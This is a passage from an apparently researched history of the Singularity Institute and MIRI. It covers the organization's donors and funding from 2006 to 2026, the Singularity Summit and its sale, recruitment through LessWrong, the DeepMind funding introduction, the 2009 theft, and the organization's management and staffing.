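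Thiel's motives are harder to judge. He believed that a technological singularity was important and desirable, took part in the Summits of 2006 and 2011, and supported the Institute for most of a decade. But he also gave to other ambitious projects, often in larger amounts. In September 2006, seven months after offering the Institute $100,000 in matching funds, he pledged $3.5 million for anti-aging research. By 2011 he had reportedly given $1.25 million to the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to found self-governing communities at sea. His Breakthrough Philanthropy conference of November 2010 showcased the Singularity Institute and seven other nonprofits with radical ideas in technology, government and human affairs.

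Thiel seems to have shared the Institute's early hopes for the Singularity more than its later fears about AI. Yudkowsky's early plan to hasten the Singularity would have suited a donor who thought it desirable and liked to back bold technology. Thiel kept giving well after the Institute turned to the dangers of AI, so that change can't have put him off at once. But his support ended as research on those dangers became MIRI's main work.

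Smaller donors often reasoned about expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of achieving it. The Institute encouraged this by appealing, in its announcement of the Tallinn-Evans drive, to people interested in "optimal philanthropy", or doing the most good per dollar. In a talk that supporters discussed in 2011, the speaker estimated that a donation would save eight lives per dollar. With about seven billion people alive, that figure implies that each dollar had roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing human extinction. By the same estimate, the Institute's entire 2010 budget had about a one-in-1,500 chance of doing so.

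Some supporters found these odds reasonable. Others objected that the talk had not justified its figures and that people reason badly about very large numbers. One asked why he should not buy malaria nets instead. Someone replied that he faced two separate choices: whether to spend his money on reducing the risk of extinction and, if so, whether the Institute was the best group to fund. Another participant thought most of the disagreement was about the second choice, since hardly anyone on the site doubted the value of preventing extinction.

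This way of thinking probably made the Institute's income more stable. A donor who pays for a one-in-1,500 chance of success already expects that the Institute will probably fail, so a year without a breakthrough gives that donor little reason to leave. A donor could still leave after deciding that the Institute had no chance, or that another group had a better one.

### Donors on the board

The Institute gave some of its donors seats on its board after the theft it discovered in 2009. A commenter on *SIAI* described a "major turnover" of the board, which by 2011 consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three recent major donors. Board members could check the bank accounts online at any time, and they reviewed transactions at monthly meetings.

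These donors had good reason to watch the money carefully, since some of it had been theirs, and they also provided continuity. According to the returns published by ProPublica, Evans was chairman by 2014 and still on the board in 2024, and he received no pay in any of those years. Over that time, Muehlhauser, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon each led MIRI. Kevin Fischer, who was treasurer in 2014, and Blake Borgeson, who joined the board by 2018, also served without pay. Both are on MIRI's current list of donors.

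The arrangement made the Institute less independent. The donors held three of the five votes, so they could outvote Vassar and Yudkowsky if they agreed among themselves. They could also stop giving, which gave the staff another reason to listen to them. It was easier for the donors to notice a missing $100,000 than a mistaken research program, and people who have already given large sums to an organization may be slow to question its purpose.

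These records contain no clear case of donors on the board forcing a change in the research. Vassar and Yudkowsky needed the support of only one of these donors to win a vote, and the donors had presumably given because they agreed with the Institute's aims. Thiel, the largest early donor, sat on the advisory board, which does not govern the charity.

The link between large gifts and board seats has since weakened. Evans had given $639,196 by April 2026, making him one of the most important individual donors in MIRI's history, though he gave far less than its largest funders. Tallinn and the cryptocurrency investor Vitalik Buterin have each given more than $1 million, but neither is listed as a director in the returns from 2014 to 2024.

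### Funding after 2013

MIRI continued to rely on a few large sources of money, but the sources changed. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $15.9 million by April 2026. It was cautious at first, partly because it worried that a larger grant would look like too strong an endorsement of MIRI's approach. After a favorable review of MIRI's research and more grants to other groups in the field, Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's yearly budget. It recommended another $7,703,750 in 2020. MIRI's total reported contributions that year were lower than this, so it must have recorded some of the grant in another year.

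The other main source was cryptocurrency. MIRI lists Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network, and three anonymous Ethereum investors among its largest donors. One of the investors gave in 2017, another in both 2018 and 2021, and the third in 2026. The list appears to run from the largest total to the smallest, and the investor who gave in 2018 and 2021 is above Open Philanthropy, so that person probably gave more than Open Philanthropy's $15.9 million.

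In 2021 MIRI received $25.8 million in contributions, more than three times as much as in 2020. The money then almost stopped.

| Year | Contributions | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | $18,752,929 | $29,612,703 |
| 2022 | $1,598,557 | –$3,422,384 | $23,759,962 |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | –$5,019,766 | $19,657,902 |
| 2024 | $595,907 | –$4,973,788 | $15,242,215 |

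By 2024 MIRI was earning more from its investments than it received in contributions. A few donors had given enough in 2021 to cover the three later deficits, which totaled $13.4 million, about $5.3 million less than the 2021 surplus. The remaining assets would have covered 28 months at the 2024 rate of spending. In 2007 the Institute could not have covered a run of deficits this way, because its large donors gave enough to expand its work but too little to build up years of reserves.

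In December 2025, MIRI returned to its wider base of supporters with its first fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker. Returning donors supplied 62% of the gifts from individuals. The fundraiser also attracted 195 new donors, a large number for MIRI, whose all-time count of contributors grew by only 399 between November 2021 and April 2026.

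MIRI raised $3.4 million, more than in any of its other fundraisers but barely half of its 2024 budget. It expected to spend much of 2026 looking for the rest. In January, however, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million shortly afterward. Together with the fundraiser, these gifts came to $16.3 million and roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. Moskovitz provided 61% of the total, and the about 350 donors to the December appeal provided 11%.

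Moskovitz was also only partly a new source of money. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, so much of the $25.9 million that MIRI has received from Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz comes from the couple's fortune.

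## Supporters and income from conferences and online writing

From 2006, the Singularity Institute reached new people mainly through the Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's online writing. The Summit took in up to $736,000 between 2010 and 2012, but much of that went toward running it. The writing was free to read, and most of the larger donors who answered a survey about 2013 had first found the organization through it.

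### The Summit and its accounts

The Institute started the Summit with Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil. Entry was free for the first two years. According to Reinhart's *SIAI*, the Institute began charging for registration and accepting sponsors in 2008. Reinhart also found conference income in the 2007 tax return, so someone may have paid before 2008.

The dates and places below come from Timelines Wiki, and the income from the program-services line in ProPublica's extract of the tax returns.

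| Summit | Place | Entry | Program income for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | Stanford | Free | – |
| September 2007 | San Francisco Bay Area | Free | – |
| October 2008 | San Jose | Paid | – |
| October 2009 | New York | Paid | – |
| August 2010 | San Francisco | Paid | $158,891 |
| October 2011 | New York | Paid | $282,134 |
| October 2012 | San Francisco | Paid | $295,086 |

Reinhart understood that all program income up to 2009 came from the Summit. Later figures may include fees for the rationality training the Institute was also offering by 2011.

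MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an undated page about the conference, puts the usual attendance at over 800. The notice for a December 2012 talk by Institute staff at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, puts it at about 1,000. On these rough figures, the 2012 income works out at between $295 and $369 per person, including any sponsorship.

The costs are harder to determine. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, reported across several sections of the tax return. Reinhart wrote that costs rose every year, that fees and sponsorship kept pace, and that the conference made its first surplus in 2010. He wrote this before he had the 2010 return, so the staff probably told him about the surplus. The surplus may also leave out the cost of some staff time. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, was executive producer of the Summits from 2010 to 2012, and if the Institute counted her salary as general management,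 the conference's reported costs were too low.

Some Summit ticket income replaced donations, so the Summit's gross income overstates what it added to the budget. In MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser acknowledged that some supporters had bought tickets instead of donating, or had donated less because they bought one. This may help explain why donations fell in 2011 while program income rose, but nobody knows how much of the fall was due to tickets.

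Reinhart also credited the conference with coverage in *Popular Science*, *Popular Mechanics*, the *Guardian* and *TIME*, and thought that networking there would lead to later donations. He hoped that hearing strange ideas discussed in respectable company would make experts less afraid to work on them, but he had no figures for either effect.

Well-known speakers at the Summit did not necessarily have much to do with the Institute. Fox (2013), in *The Singularity Wars*, a short history by a supporter who had followed the organization since 2005, described the Summit as "always off-topic" for it. Speakers talked about whatever technology interested them, and even the Institute's own people often strayed from AI. Kurzweil was listed as a member of the Institute's board for some years. In the comments on Fox's post, someone who had seen the board minutes said that for most of that time Kurzweil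 hadn't known he was on the board, because of a misunderstanding with Tyler Emerson.

### Why the Institute sold it

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December 2012 that it was acquiring the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org domain. Kurzweil had co-founded the university, which taught courses on new technology to business leaders and students. The Institute was to remain a co-producer of the Summit in some later years. Neither side's announcement gave a price, and the best available clue is the $332,324 gain on asset sales in the Institute's 2012 return.

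Muehlhauser said the conference had served its purpose. He told supporters in the Singularity Institute's December newsletter that the organization had largely been building a movement for twelve years, and now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers if it could afford to pay them. He called this "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". In the buyer's press release he added that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. The institute, which was worried about self-improving AI, now shared the word with people who were excited about gadgets.

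The sale also made financial sense. If a third of the 2012 program income was surplus, a generous assumption for an event that had only recently started to cover its costs, selling would have cost the Institute about $98,000 a year, and the gain on the sale would have covered more than three years of that loss. The Summit was also losing Willey and Vassar, so a conference in 2013 would have needed new organizers.

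At least one donor was "delighted", writing under Fox's post that it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't really agree with the Institute and that he was now likely to give more. Michael Anissimov, the media director, left in January 2013 after the sale and the change of strategy, but continued to volunteer.

Losing the Summit did no visible damage to fundraising. Donations grew by about 75% in 2013, which MIRI counted from March to the following February because gifts to its winter drives often arrive late. Most of the growth came from Jed McCaleb's gift of $525,000 in the digital currency XRP. Without it, the total would still have been roughly a sixth higher than the year before.

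### Writing to find recruits

In April 2003, before the first Summit, Yudkowsky was telling supporters about a planned book on rationality that would attract talented people. The book turned into posts on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog the economist Robin Hanson launched in November 2006, where Yudkowsky wrote about probability, self-deception, ethics and AI. He opened LessWrong in February 2009 and that April finished the long series of essays that readers call the Sequences.

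Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in installments from February 2010 to March 2015. The free novel retells J. K. Rowling's story to illustrate good and bad reasoning, and it could reach people who would never have read an essay about AI.

In a reply to Fox, a writer who seems to have been on the staff explained why the Institute, an AI charity, put so much work into general reasoning. Its articles about future technology had attracted too few people who could think about the future "in non-crazy ways", so Yudkowsky set out to gather a community around good thinking and returned to AI once he had one. The AI writing had brought in some valuable people, including Edwin Evans, later the board's chairman, and Louie Helm, who helped with fundraising, but not enough. Fox had found the Institute's website by chance in 2005 and had assumed that others would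 too, but he conceded that the rationality work had done much better at bringing in good people.

This account comes from insiders looking back on a strategy that worked, and they may remember it as more deliberate than it was. But the 2003 plan for a book supports their account, because it predates any success.

### From reader to fellow to employee

The Institute began a summer internship program in June 2008 and the Visiting Fellows Program in 2009. Visiting fellows stayed for several weeks and worked on papers, talks and other projects. Many were undergraduates or graduate students in fields related to AI. According to Timelines Wiki, many fellows had first encountered the Institute through LessWrong, and the program became an important source of later researchers.

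Visiting fellowships were a cheap way to try people out. The Institute could see how someone worked before offering a salary, and fellows could find out whether they could tolerate working there. Fellows also produced research. Peter de Blanc, for example, wrote a 2009 paper on whether expected-utility calculations converge for a universal AI, and others presented work at conferences on computing and philosophy.

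Interns could rise quickly. Willey started in September 2009 with administrative tasks and discovered the theft that November. She was chief compliance officer by the end of the year and chief operating officer by April 2010. Muehlhauser went from intern to executive director in seven months. These promotions probably reflect the Institute's shortage of managers as much as the quality of its interns, but a larger charity would have had to advertise both jobs and pay market rates.

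Benja Fallenstein is the clearest example of a LessWrong writer who became a researcher. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute named Fallenstein, then a mathematics student at the University of Vienna, a research associate. Fallenstein had posted on LessWrong about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. By 2019 MIRI's tax returns listed Fallenstein among its best-paid employees.

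Some supporters also filled several roles at once. Mihály Barasz, who worked at Google, took part in the Institute's week-long mathematics workshop in November 2012, became a research associate in December, and was one of eight people who backed that winter's matching drive. Ethan Dickinson, the volunteer profiled in the same newsletter, had become interested in rationality through the Harry Potter story and had transcribed videos of the 2012 Summit.

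LessWrong also supplied unpaid research. Muehlhauser compiled more than 50 pieces of original research from the site, including Wei Dai's posts on a new decision theory (a formal account of how an agent should choose). Many people had written these posts in their own time, on problems the Institute cared about, and tax returns don't show the value of their work.

The site also helped persuade people who agreed with the Institute to donate. Reinhart became interested in donating after reading there about the visiting fellows and a rationality boot camp. He ended his analysis by asking donors to announce their gifts publicly, and cited Yudkowsky's essay "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate", which argues that people who pride themselves on independent thought are bad at supporting a common cause. In the comments, Helm asked readers to give through the Institute's page on Causes, a fundraising service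 on Facebook, where the total was stuck at $9,606.01. A reader soon reported that it had passed $10,000. That total was tiny beside the Institute's yearly donations, which suggests that an appeal to the wider public would have raised little.

### What donors remembered

The best evidence on whether online writing attracted donors is a survey reported in MIRI's *2013 in Review*. Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 that year how they first came into contact with the organization, and about 35 people answered.

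| First contact | Donors | Share of about 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's posts on *Overcoming Bias* or LessWrong | 21 | 60% |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | 4 | 11% |
| Everything else | about 10 | 29% |

Later accounts mention "at least four major donors" who came through the fan fiction. That is correct only if someone who gave $3,000 counts as a major donor. MIRI did not publish how much these four gave.

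The count is also a poor guide to where most of the money came from. McCaleb, Thiel and Jaan Tallinn together gave $875,000 in the same fundraising year, more than half of what MIRI raised. The 25 donors who came through Yudkowsky's writing each gave over $3,000, so their total was more than $75,000, but the survey doesn't show how much more. Thiel can't have found the Institute through the essays, because his first matching gift came months before *Overcoming Bias* opened.

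Donors who recalled reading Yudkowsky before they gave might have given anyway. Many LessWrong readers were already interested in AI and might have found the Institute as Fox did. A donor's first contact may also not be what persuaded them to give. Someone could have started with the Harry Potter story, moved on to the essays and decided to give only after a conversation at a Summit.

The survey covered only people who gave, so it can't show what proportion of readers did. Some read a great deal and were not persuaded. In a 2010 discussion on the blog of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, one participant recommended a set of LessWrong posts to a man who preferred to relieve present suffering, but he had already read them. The survey may also undercount donors who came through LessWrong, because some donors who had paid for the rationality work switched to the Center for Applied Rationality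 before the survey, and they were especially likely to have come that way.

For a few people there is better evidence of what led them to give. In MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014), an anonymous supporter wrote that the decision to give had depended heavily on the organization's relationship with LessWrong, where discussions had convinced the donor that Friendly AI was more pressing than earlier concerns. MIRI chose the story for publication, so it may not be typical, but the donor describes being persuaded and not just introduced to the organization. Together with the survey, the story is good evidence that the writing enlarged the group of people giving several thousand dollars a year, though it explains much less about the largest gifts.

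### What the outreach cost

Yudkowsky's time was the main expense of the online writing. His salary from November 2006 to April 2009 was roughly $200,000, but he also did other work in those years, so the writing cost less than that. This was inexpensive for a charity looking for donors and staff.

The larger drawback of the rationality work was the research it displaced. Fox thought the work had been highly successful at finding committed people but "a distraction" as a strategy for protecting humanity from AI. The publication counts partly support his view. At the end of 2012, the Institute claimed more than 30 research papers in twelve years. In a mid-2013 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2013) listed six new ones since the start of the year.

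Stopping the outreach can't account for all of that increase. The November 2012 workshop had already produced a result that its participants expected to be worth one to three papers, and by then the organization was drawing on mathematicians it had spent years attracting. In 2006, there were probably few people, if any, whom Muehlhauser could have invited to such a workshop. The outreach delayed research but also made it possible, and the available records don't show whether a smaller effort would have been enough.

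The other drawback was that the audience already leaned toward the Institute's views. MIRI admitted in 2014 that it remained "very difficult" to win donors who had not had long exposure to effective altruism (the effort to use evidence to do as much good as possible), rationality or the risks of AI. It therefore steered new contacts toward those communities first and asked for money later. This was sensible fundraising, but it meant that most people who judged the Institute's case had learned how to judge it from people sympathetic to the Institute. The anonymous donor did look at MIRI's papers and check some facts, but called this largely "sanity-checking" after deciding to give.

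The reply to Fox shows the same difficulty. Its writer counted the community as a success partly because its members could see that human values are fragile and complex. This was one of the Institute's main premises, so accepting it had come to count as part of thinking well. LessWrong published criticism, some of it severe, and Reinhart's readers freely questioned the Institute's salaries and security. Still, a charity in this position can have loyal donors without having persuaded many outsiders, and when the Institute sold the Summit, it lost the one large event where it regularly paid to give people who disagreed with it a stage.

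The online writing reached a few influential outsiders. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), co-founder Holden Karnofsky said he knew of the subject only from LessWrong, *Overcoming Bias* and talking to Vassar. He planned to attend that year's Summit but did not recommend giving to the Institute.

### The DeepMind introduction

The 2010 Summit may also have helped to start DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI companies. Two of its three founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke at the Summit in August, and Thiel became the company's first important investor. The best account, *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), draws on New York Times interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. It places the founders' meeting with Thiel at a cocktail party in his San Francisco townhouse.

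Hassabis had prepared for a year. As Business Insider retells the newspaper's story, he knew Thiel loved chess, so he talked to Thiel about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths. Thiel agreed to see the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

According to LittleSis, a database of connections between influential people, the two men instead met at Yudkowsky's annual conference. Both versions could be true if the party was for the Summit's speakers. Alton writes in *The end is nigh*, a *Spectator* article, that Yudkowsky himself helped introduce the founders to their first funder. There is good evidence for some connection, but who introduced whom is less certain than the investment.

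Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later used the episode against Yudkowsky. In a February 2023 post that the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced, he wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded when artificial general intelligence was far outside respectable opinion, and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew the people involved, but he also had a reason to tease Yudkowsky, who was publicly warning that companies like his might kill everyone.

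Whether the introduction sped up AI depends on what Hassabis would have done without it. He had been planning his approach to Thiel for a year, so he would probably have tried to meet him another way. But few investors would have wanted such a company in 2010. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 LessWrong review of a book about DeepMind, reports that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he would not invest more because the company had become too expensive and mainstream. Other investors were evidently interested by then. Tallinn, another of the Institute's donors, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. The introduction therefore probably had more effect on when DeepMind started than on whether someone would eventually fund such a company.

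Some people in the Institute's circle don't regret the result, even if it did speed up AI development. One argued that advanced AI might otherwise have come from the finance industry or from companies less interested in safety. By 2010, however, Yudkowsky feared the kind of system that DeepMind hoped to build, and Thiel put more money into DeepMind than he and his foundation ever gave the Institute, by MIRI's count.

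## How insiders described the running of the organization

Yudkowsky's essays and the Summits revealed little about how the staff ran the Institute. Most of the public testimony about this comes from an argument on LessWrong in May 2012. Holden Karnofsky had just published a long criticism, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in which he counted the 2009 theft against the Institute. In the comments, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and several people who had worked around them disagreed about what had gone wrong and why.

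The insiders all had something at stake. Muehlhauser had been executive director for six months and wanted donors to see progress, so he benefited from describing the years before him as bleak. But his account also embarrassed colleagues he still worked with, which makes it easier to believe. Yudkowsky was defending his own record.

### The theft of 2009

In 2009 a contractor took $118,803 from the Institute. Amy Willey, then an intern, discovered the loss that November. She later told GiveWell that the Institute's gross receipts for the year were $631,794, so the loss equaled 19% of receipts. It was also more than the combined annual salaries of the president and the chief operating officer, based on the figures in Karnofsky's (2011) notes from a conversation with the staff.

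The Institute did not know the full amount at first. An early report of an arrest that December put the loss at $51,000 and listed charges of embezzlement, larceny and conspiracy. Vassar wrote to supporters that month that the staff had trusted this person and that he couldn't say much while the case was open.

As one supporter understood it, the contractor was the only person with the relevant access to the accounts, because the job required it. The Institute's chief financial officer was an accountant who split her time among three nonprofits and cost the Institute about $33,000 a year. A participant in the 2012 discussion, who had evidently been close to the fellows program, recalled that people informally expected her to watch for theft. Nobody seems to have made this a definite duty. The board was not a safeguard either, and it began to meet monthly only in February 2010. Muehlhauser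 credited Willey with building a "real" board.

The board discussed whether to tell donors about the theft and expected them to react badly. Yudkowsky later gave three reasons for telling them anyway: the Institute didn't want secrets that someone could expose, it owed its donors honesty, and he had read that a typical embezzler steals from many nonprofits before one reports the crime. This flattering account comes from a board member, but the Institute did report the theft on its tax return. Muehlhauser said he knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody.

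According to a commenter on *SIAI*, the Institute pressed criminal charges instead of suing in order to deter future thefts from it. By May 2012 it had also won stipulated judgments (court orders on terms both sides accept) for much of the money, and Muehlhauser expected hearings about the rest. (He dated the theft to 2010, but the tax return and Vassar's letter place it in 2009.) Such a judgment only establishes what someone owes. In 2011 a supporter believed that most of the money had not been recovered, and in 2012 Muehlhauser did not say how much had been.

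The Institute let the new board watch the accounts, and soon only the president and the chief operating officer had any other access to them. Willey began compiling monthly financial reports in December 2010. By 2012 the staff had consolidated the bank accounts, and three or four people checked them regularly.

The theft led the Institute to guard its bank accounts, but not to reform its management more generally. Its ordinary bookkeeping improved much more slowly. According to Muehlhauser, the Institute was still ignoring its accountant's recommendations in the summer of 2011, more than a year and a half after Willey found the theft. In mid-2012 Muehlhauser was interviewing bookkeepers because the records were not yet ready for an audit.

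The Institute could carry on because the theft used up a surplus rather than the next month's wages, and because it was small enough for one rich donor to replace the loss. Peter Thiel gave about $250,000 in the year before the February 2011 conversation with GiveWell, more than twice the amount stolen. The Institute's small size also made the theft easier, since one person could control the money without a colleague checking.

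Some people held the theft against the Institute. A commenter on *SIAI* called the theft "totally embarrassing" for a group that wanted to protect humanity from disaster. Another argued that thieves could take code as easily as money, and wanted security as strict as that of laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. In 2012 an accounting student told a friend that he would never give to a charity without an outside audit. Brandon Reinhart found the theft in the tax return but still decided to donate.

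### What Muehlhauser found and changed

When Muehlhauser began as an intern in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate, because he could see the organization from the inside and "it wasn't pretty". He said at least one colleague had felt the same. In May 2012 he published a list of what had changed since September 2011, when he joined the research staff and Louie Helm became director of development.

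| Area | Before September 2011 | May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Donor records | No database, or a badly broken one | A comprehensive database |
| Planning | No strategic plan | A plan with the board's approval |
| Reports to supporters | Very few | Monthly progress reports and three question-and-answer sessions |
| Supervision | Little direct management and no work logs | Regular meetings with each employee and shared work logs |
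| Project costs | Almost no detailed tracking, except for the 2011 Summit | Spreadsheets for major projects, with a summary for the board |
| Bookkeeping | Poor practice, against the accountant's advice | Meetings with consultants and a search for a bookkeeper |
| Division of work | Staff did nearly everything | Remote collaborators did most tasks |

Some of these changes were unfinished. Muehlhauser thought the Institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

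The lack of a donor database is the most surprising item, because the Institute depended on donations. In 2011, someone compiling a list of people who had given $1,000 or more had to go through thousands of PayPal records that mixed donations with Summit payments. Without a database, the Institute couldn't easily notice when a regular donor stopped giving. It kept most of its income anyway, which suggests that its larger donors didn't need much attention or that Vassar and others looked after them personally.

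Muehlhauser also credited Willey with tracking the Summit's costs, looking for sponsors and helping cancel programs that seemed not worth their cost, all before his time. The improvements therefore began soon after the theft, though he thought they had sped up considerably since September 2011.

In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser said that as an intern he had spent over a hundred hours working with everyone in the organization on its first strategic plan. The participant close to the fellows program remembered several earlier attempts, which had taken between 400 and 1,800 hours altogether. Each time, the people involved decided that they would not finish soon enough to justify the effort. They came away with a shared sense of the Institute's options that they found hard to explain to others. Muehlhauser could draw on that understanding when he interviewed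 them, so the earlier attempts may have shortened his work.

Yudkowsky replied that the listed reforms could not have happened without more money than the Institute had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that a donor database, work logs, staff dinners and a closer watch on the bank accounts had cost very little, and that each bibliography and reading list had taken him 10 to 25 hours. Other reforms, he said, had cost less than things the Institute had already paid for, such as Ben Goertzel's AI research and apartments for visiting fellows.

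He had no management experience, so he read what experts recommended, consulted people who had solved the same problem, and did what they said. Much of this advice was in a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he recalled that when he telephoned the Institute's advisors, most of them told him that nobody from the Institute had ever asked for their advice. He concluded that a gap in "general rationality" had held back the Institute, which taught rationality.

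Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame everything on a lack of money. He said he had known that he couldn't run the organization, and the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Donations had let it survive until it found Muehlhauser, and had let it risk paying him to stay well before anyone knew he would become executive director. After a further conversation, Muehlhauser said that several of Yudkowsky's apparent blunders now seemed less like mistakes, or at least harder to foresee.

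Ignorance explains only part of the delay. Another participant reported that Yudkowsky had read the same beginner's guide in 2000, when he was founding the Institute. Anna Salamon, a researcher who managed the fellows program for a time, had also read beginners' books on management and personal productivity. This participant thought that after 2008 people were too exhausted by other problems to deal with these organizational ones and hoped someone better suited would. Vassar was close to burnout and busy trying to change how people thought about risks to humanity. He had some success in drawing the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter into academic work on the Singularity.

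Muehlhauser was right that the reforms were cheap, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, somebody had to be on the payroll long enough to carry them out. Timelines Wiki credits Muehlhauser with making the organization more professional and improving its relations with donors. Donations rose in 2012, which fits that view, though the larger gains came later and also had other causes. His reforms can't explain how the Institute survived the eleven years before them.

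### Working conditions

The Institute depended on volunteers from the start. It appointed Christian Rovner as volunteer coordinator in September 2002 and opened a mailing list for volunteers a month later, according to Timelines Wiki. Michael Anissimov was a volunteer before he became advocacy director in 2004.

By early 2011 the Singularity Institute also housed some of the people who worked for it. Fellows received room and board, and the program cost about $15,000 a month, according to Karnofsky's notes. Jasen Murray, who ran the program, and two of the researchers received another $1,500 a month each. The offices that year were apartments in downtown Berkeley, and the staff said they wanted to improve their "living/working facilities".

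The fellows program also mixed home and work. According to a participant who had offered to help run the Institute, it scored people with an internal point system. Fellows earned points for writing conference papers, winning approval on LessWrong, cleaning the house, and giving others rides, but not for other administrative work or for improving the organization. When the participant volunteered to do that work, they were told that someone so competent should start another business.

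The scoring system contradicts the other participant's memory that the fellows program was partly meant to find replacements for the existing managers. It is better evidence than that memory because it shows what the program rewarded at the time. The program did bring in capable people, but it apparently found managers by accident.

Employees lived modestly for the San Francisco Bay Area. In May 2012 Muehlhauser was working about 60 hours a week for $48,000 a year, or $15.38 an hour, and had less than $6,000 in the bank. Most of his colleagues rented single rooms. He complained that he couldn't afford a taxi to the eye doctor, so he spent an hour and a half each way on buses when he would otherwise have been working for the Institute. One participant was fairly sure that Salamon and the researcher Steve Rayhawk had once lived in Silicon Valley on about $20,000 a year each.

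Some supporters were unmoved. One worked out that $48,000 left about $3,000 a month after tax, enough for a one-bedroom apartment in Berkeley, daily meals and $900 for everything else. That is a fair budget for a healthy young person without children, but it leaves little for retirement or a family. An organization that pays such salaries will most easily recruit people in their twenties, who are the least likely to have management experience.

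### Why people stayed

Muehlhauser plainly believed in the mission. He defended his salary by asking how future civilizations would judge a decision that left him riding buses when he could have been reducing the risk of human extinction. But he said that he could not get by on less and would leave if the Institute cut his pay. A supporter of the Institute's goals replied that even committed people will accept only a somewhat lower salary to do good, and that he could not have accepted the cut the staff were taking.

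Friendship was probably a stronger reason to stay for the fellows, who lived together, than for the employees. Before September 2011 the staff were "largely separated", in Muehlhauser's words, and many hardly knew one another, so they can't have stayed mainly for each other's company. He needed about a dozen staff dinners to make them more of a team.

Many of them also had opportunities at the Institute that they would have struggled to find elsewhere. A critic in the 2012 discussion said that Muehlhauser had the freedom every researcher dreams of, and collaborators who put in most of the hours on a dozen papers, before he had made any original discovery. Muehlhauser answered that think tanks and private companies also employ people who publish research, and that some donors liked his earlier papers. Both points are reasonable, but a university would hardly have given him that position.

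There is less evidence that people stayed out of attachment to Yudkowsky. Staff members criticized him in public without leaving. Yudkowsky accepted an untrained former intern as executive director, and one participant could think of no other established organization that would have handed over power like this. Yudkowsky kept his board seat and remained the leading researcher. He disliked the work he gave up and thought he did it badly, but many founders refuse to give up even that kind of work.

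### Dependence on the founder

The Institute could replace its managers, but it had nobody to replace Yudkowsky as a source of ideas. It survived the departures of Emerson and Vassar, but when Yudkowsky changed his mind, projects could end. In July 2001 the Institute began developing Flare, a programming language meant to help build AI, under Dmitriy Myshkin, and it canceled the project in 2003. The staff told Karnofsky that Flare might have become an impressive achievement, but Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem. They offered this as one reason the Institute had so little to show outsiders.

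The Institute also relied on Yudkowsky's writing to explain its ideas. Muehlhauser wrote that before September 2011, newcomers who wanted a plain-language introduction to AI risk had to read either an academic chapter by Yudkowsky or his Sequences, which run to more than a million words. Muehlhauser considered Yudkowsky's decision theory the Institute's main technical breakthrough, but nobody had explained it in a form that most specialists could follow. The Institute hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to do so.

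Muehlhauser did not see himself as a substitute for Yudkowsky. He described his own papers as mostly summaries of other people's ideas and said the Institute would have to look elsewhere for new insights into decision theory and Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was not entirely alone, since he had worked on Friendly AI for a year with Marcello Herreshoff and other staff wrote papers. He never left, so there is no way to know whether donors would have kept funding the Institute without him.

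### Commitment and weak management

Committed people made the Institute cheaper to run, which may partly explain how it survived poor management. They accepted low pay, worked long hours and took on jobs for which they had no training. Two of the people who did most to repair the organization, Willey and Muehlhauser, had come as interns. But commitment did not protect the bank account or produce a donor database. Some of the hardest work went into plans that nobody finished, and the effort wore people out. A participant who had seen several struggling charities up close, including Wikimedia's first attempt at a British branch, said that members of such charities achieve small things by enormous effort until they burn out.

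The opposite explanation is that loyal donors allowed poor management to last. Yudkowsky's account supports this, since he said the Institute could survive only because enough money came in regardless. Another participant guessed that it had been run about as well as most new nonprofits, or slightly better, but much worse than most that survive. In this participant's view, the usual badly run nonprofit closes because it never finds a donor like Peter Thiel. The participant with experience of other charities thought the Institute was quite normal, and added that an ineffective nonprofit can last for years when a business would have failed, because its members believe nobody else is doing the work.

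The second explanation fits the years before 2011 better. Most of Muehlhauser's reforms cost so little that a large donor could have insisted on them years earlier as a condition of the next gift. After the theft, three donors joined the board, and controls on the bank accounts quickly improved. But if a donor had simply stopped giving in 2010, the Institute might have closed before it hired anyone able to fix it.

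People who might have done original work on Friendly AI kept turning down jobs at the Institute, including two in the three weeks before Muehlhauser wrote. He thought the state of the organization, past and present, might be part of the reason.

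## What outside evaluators and the publication record show

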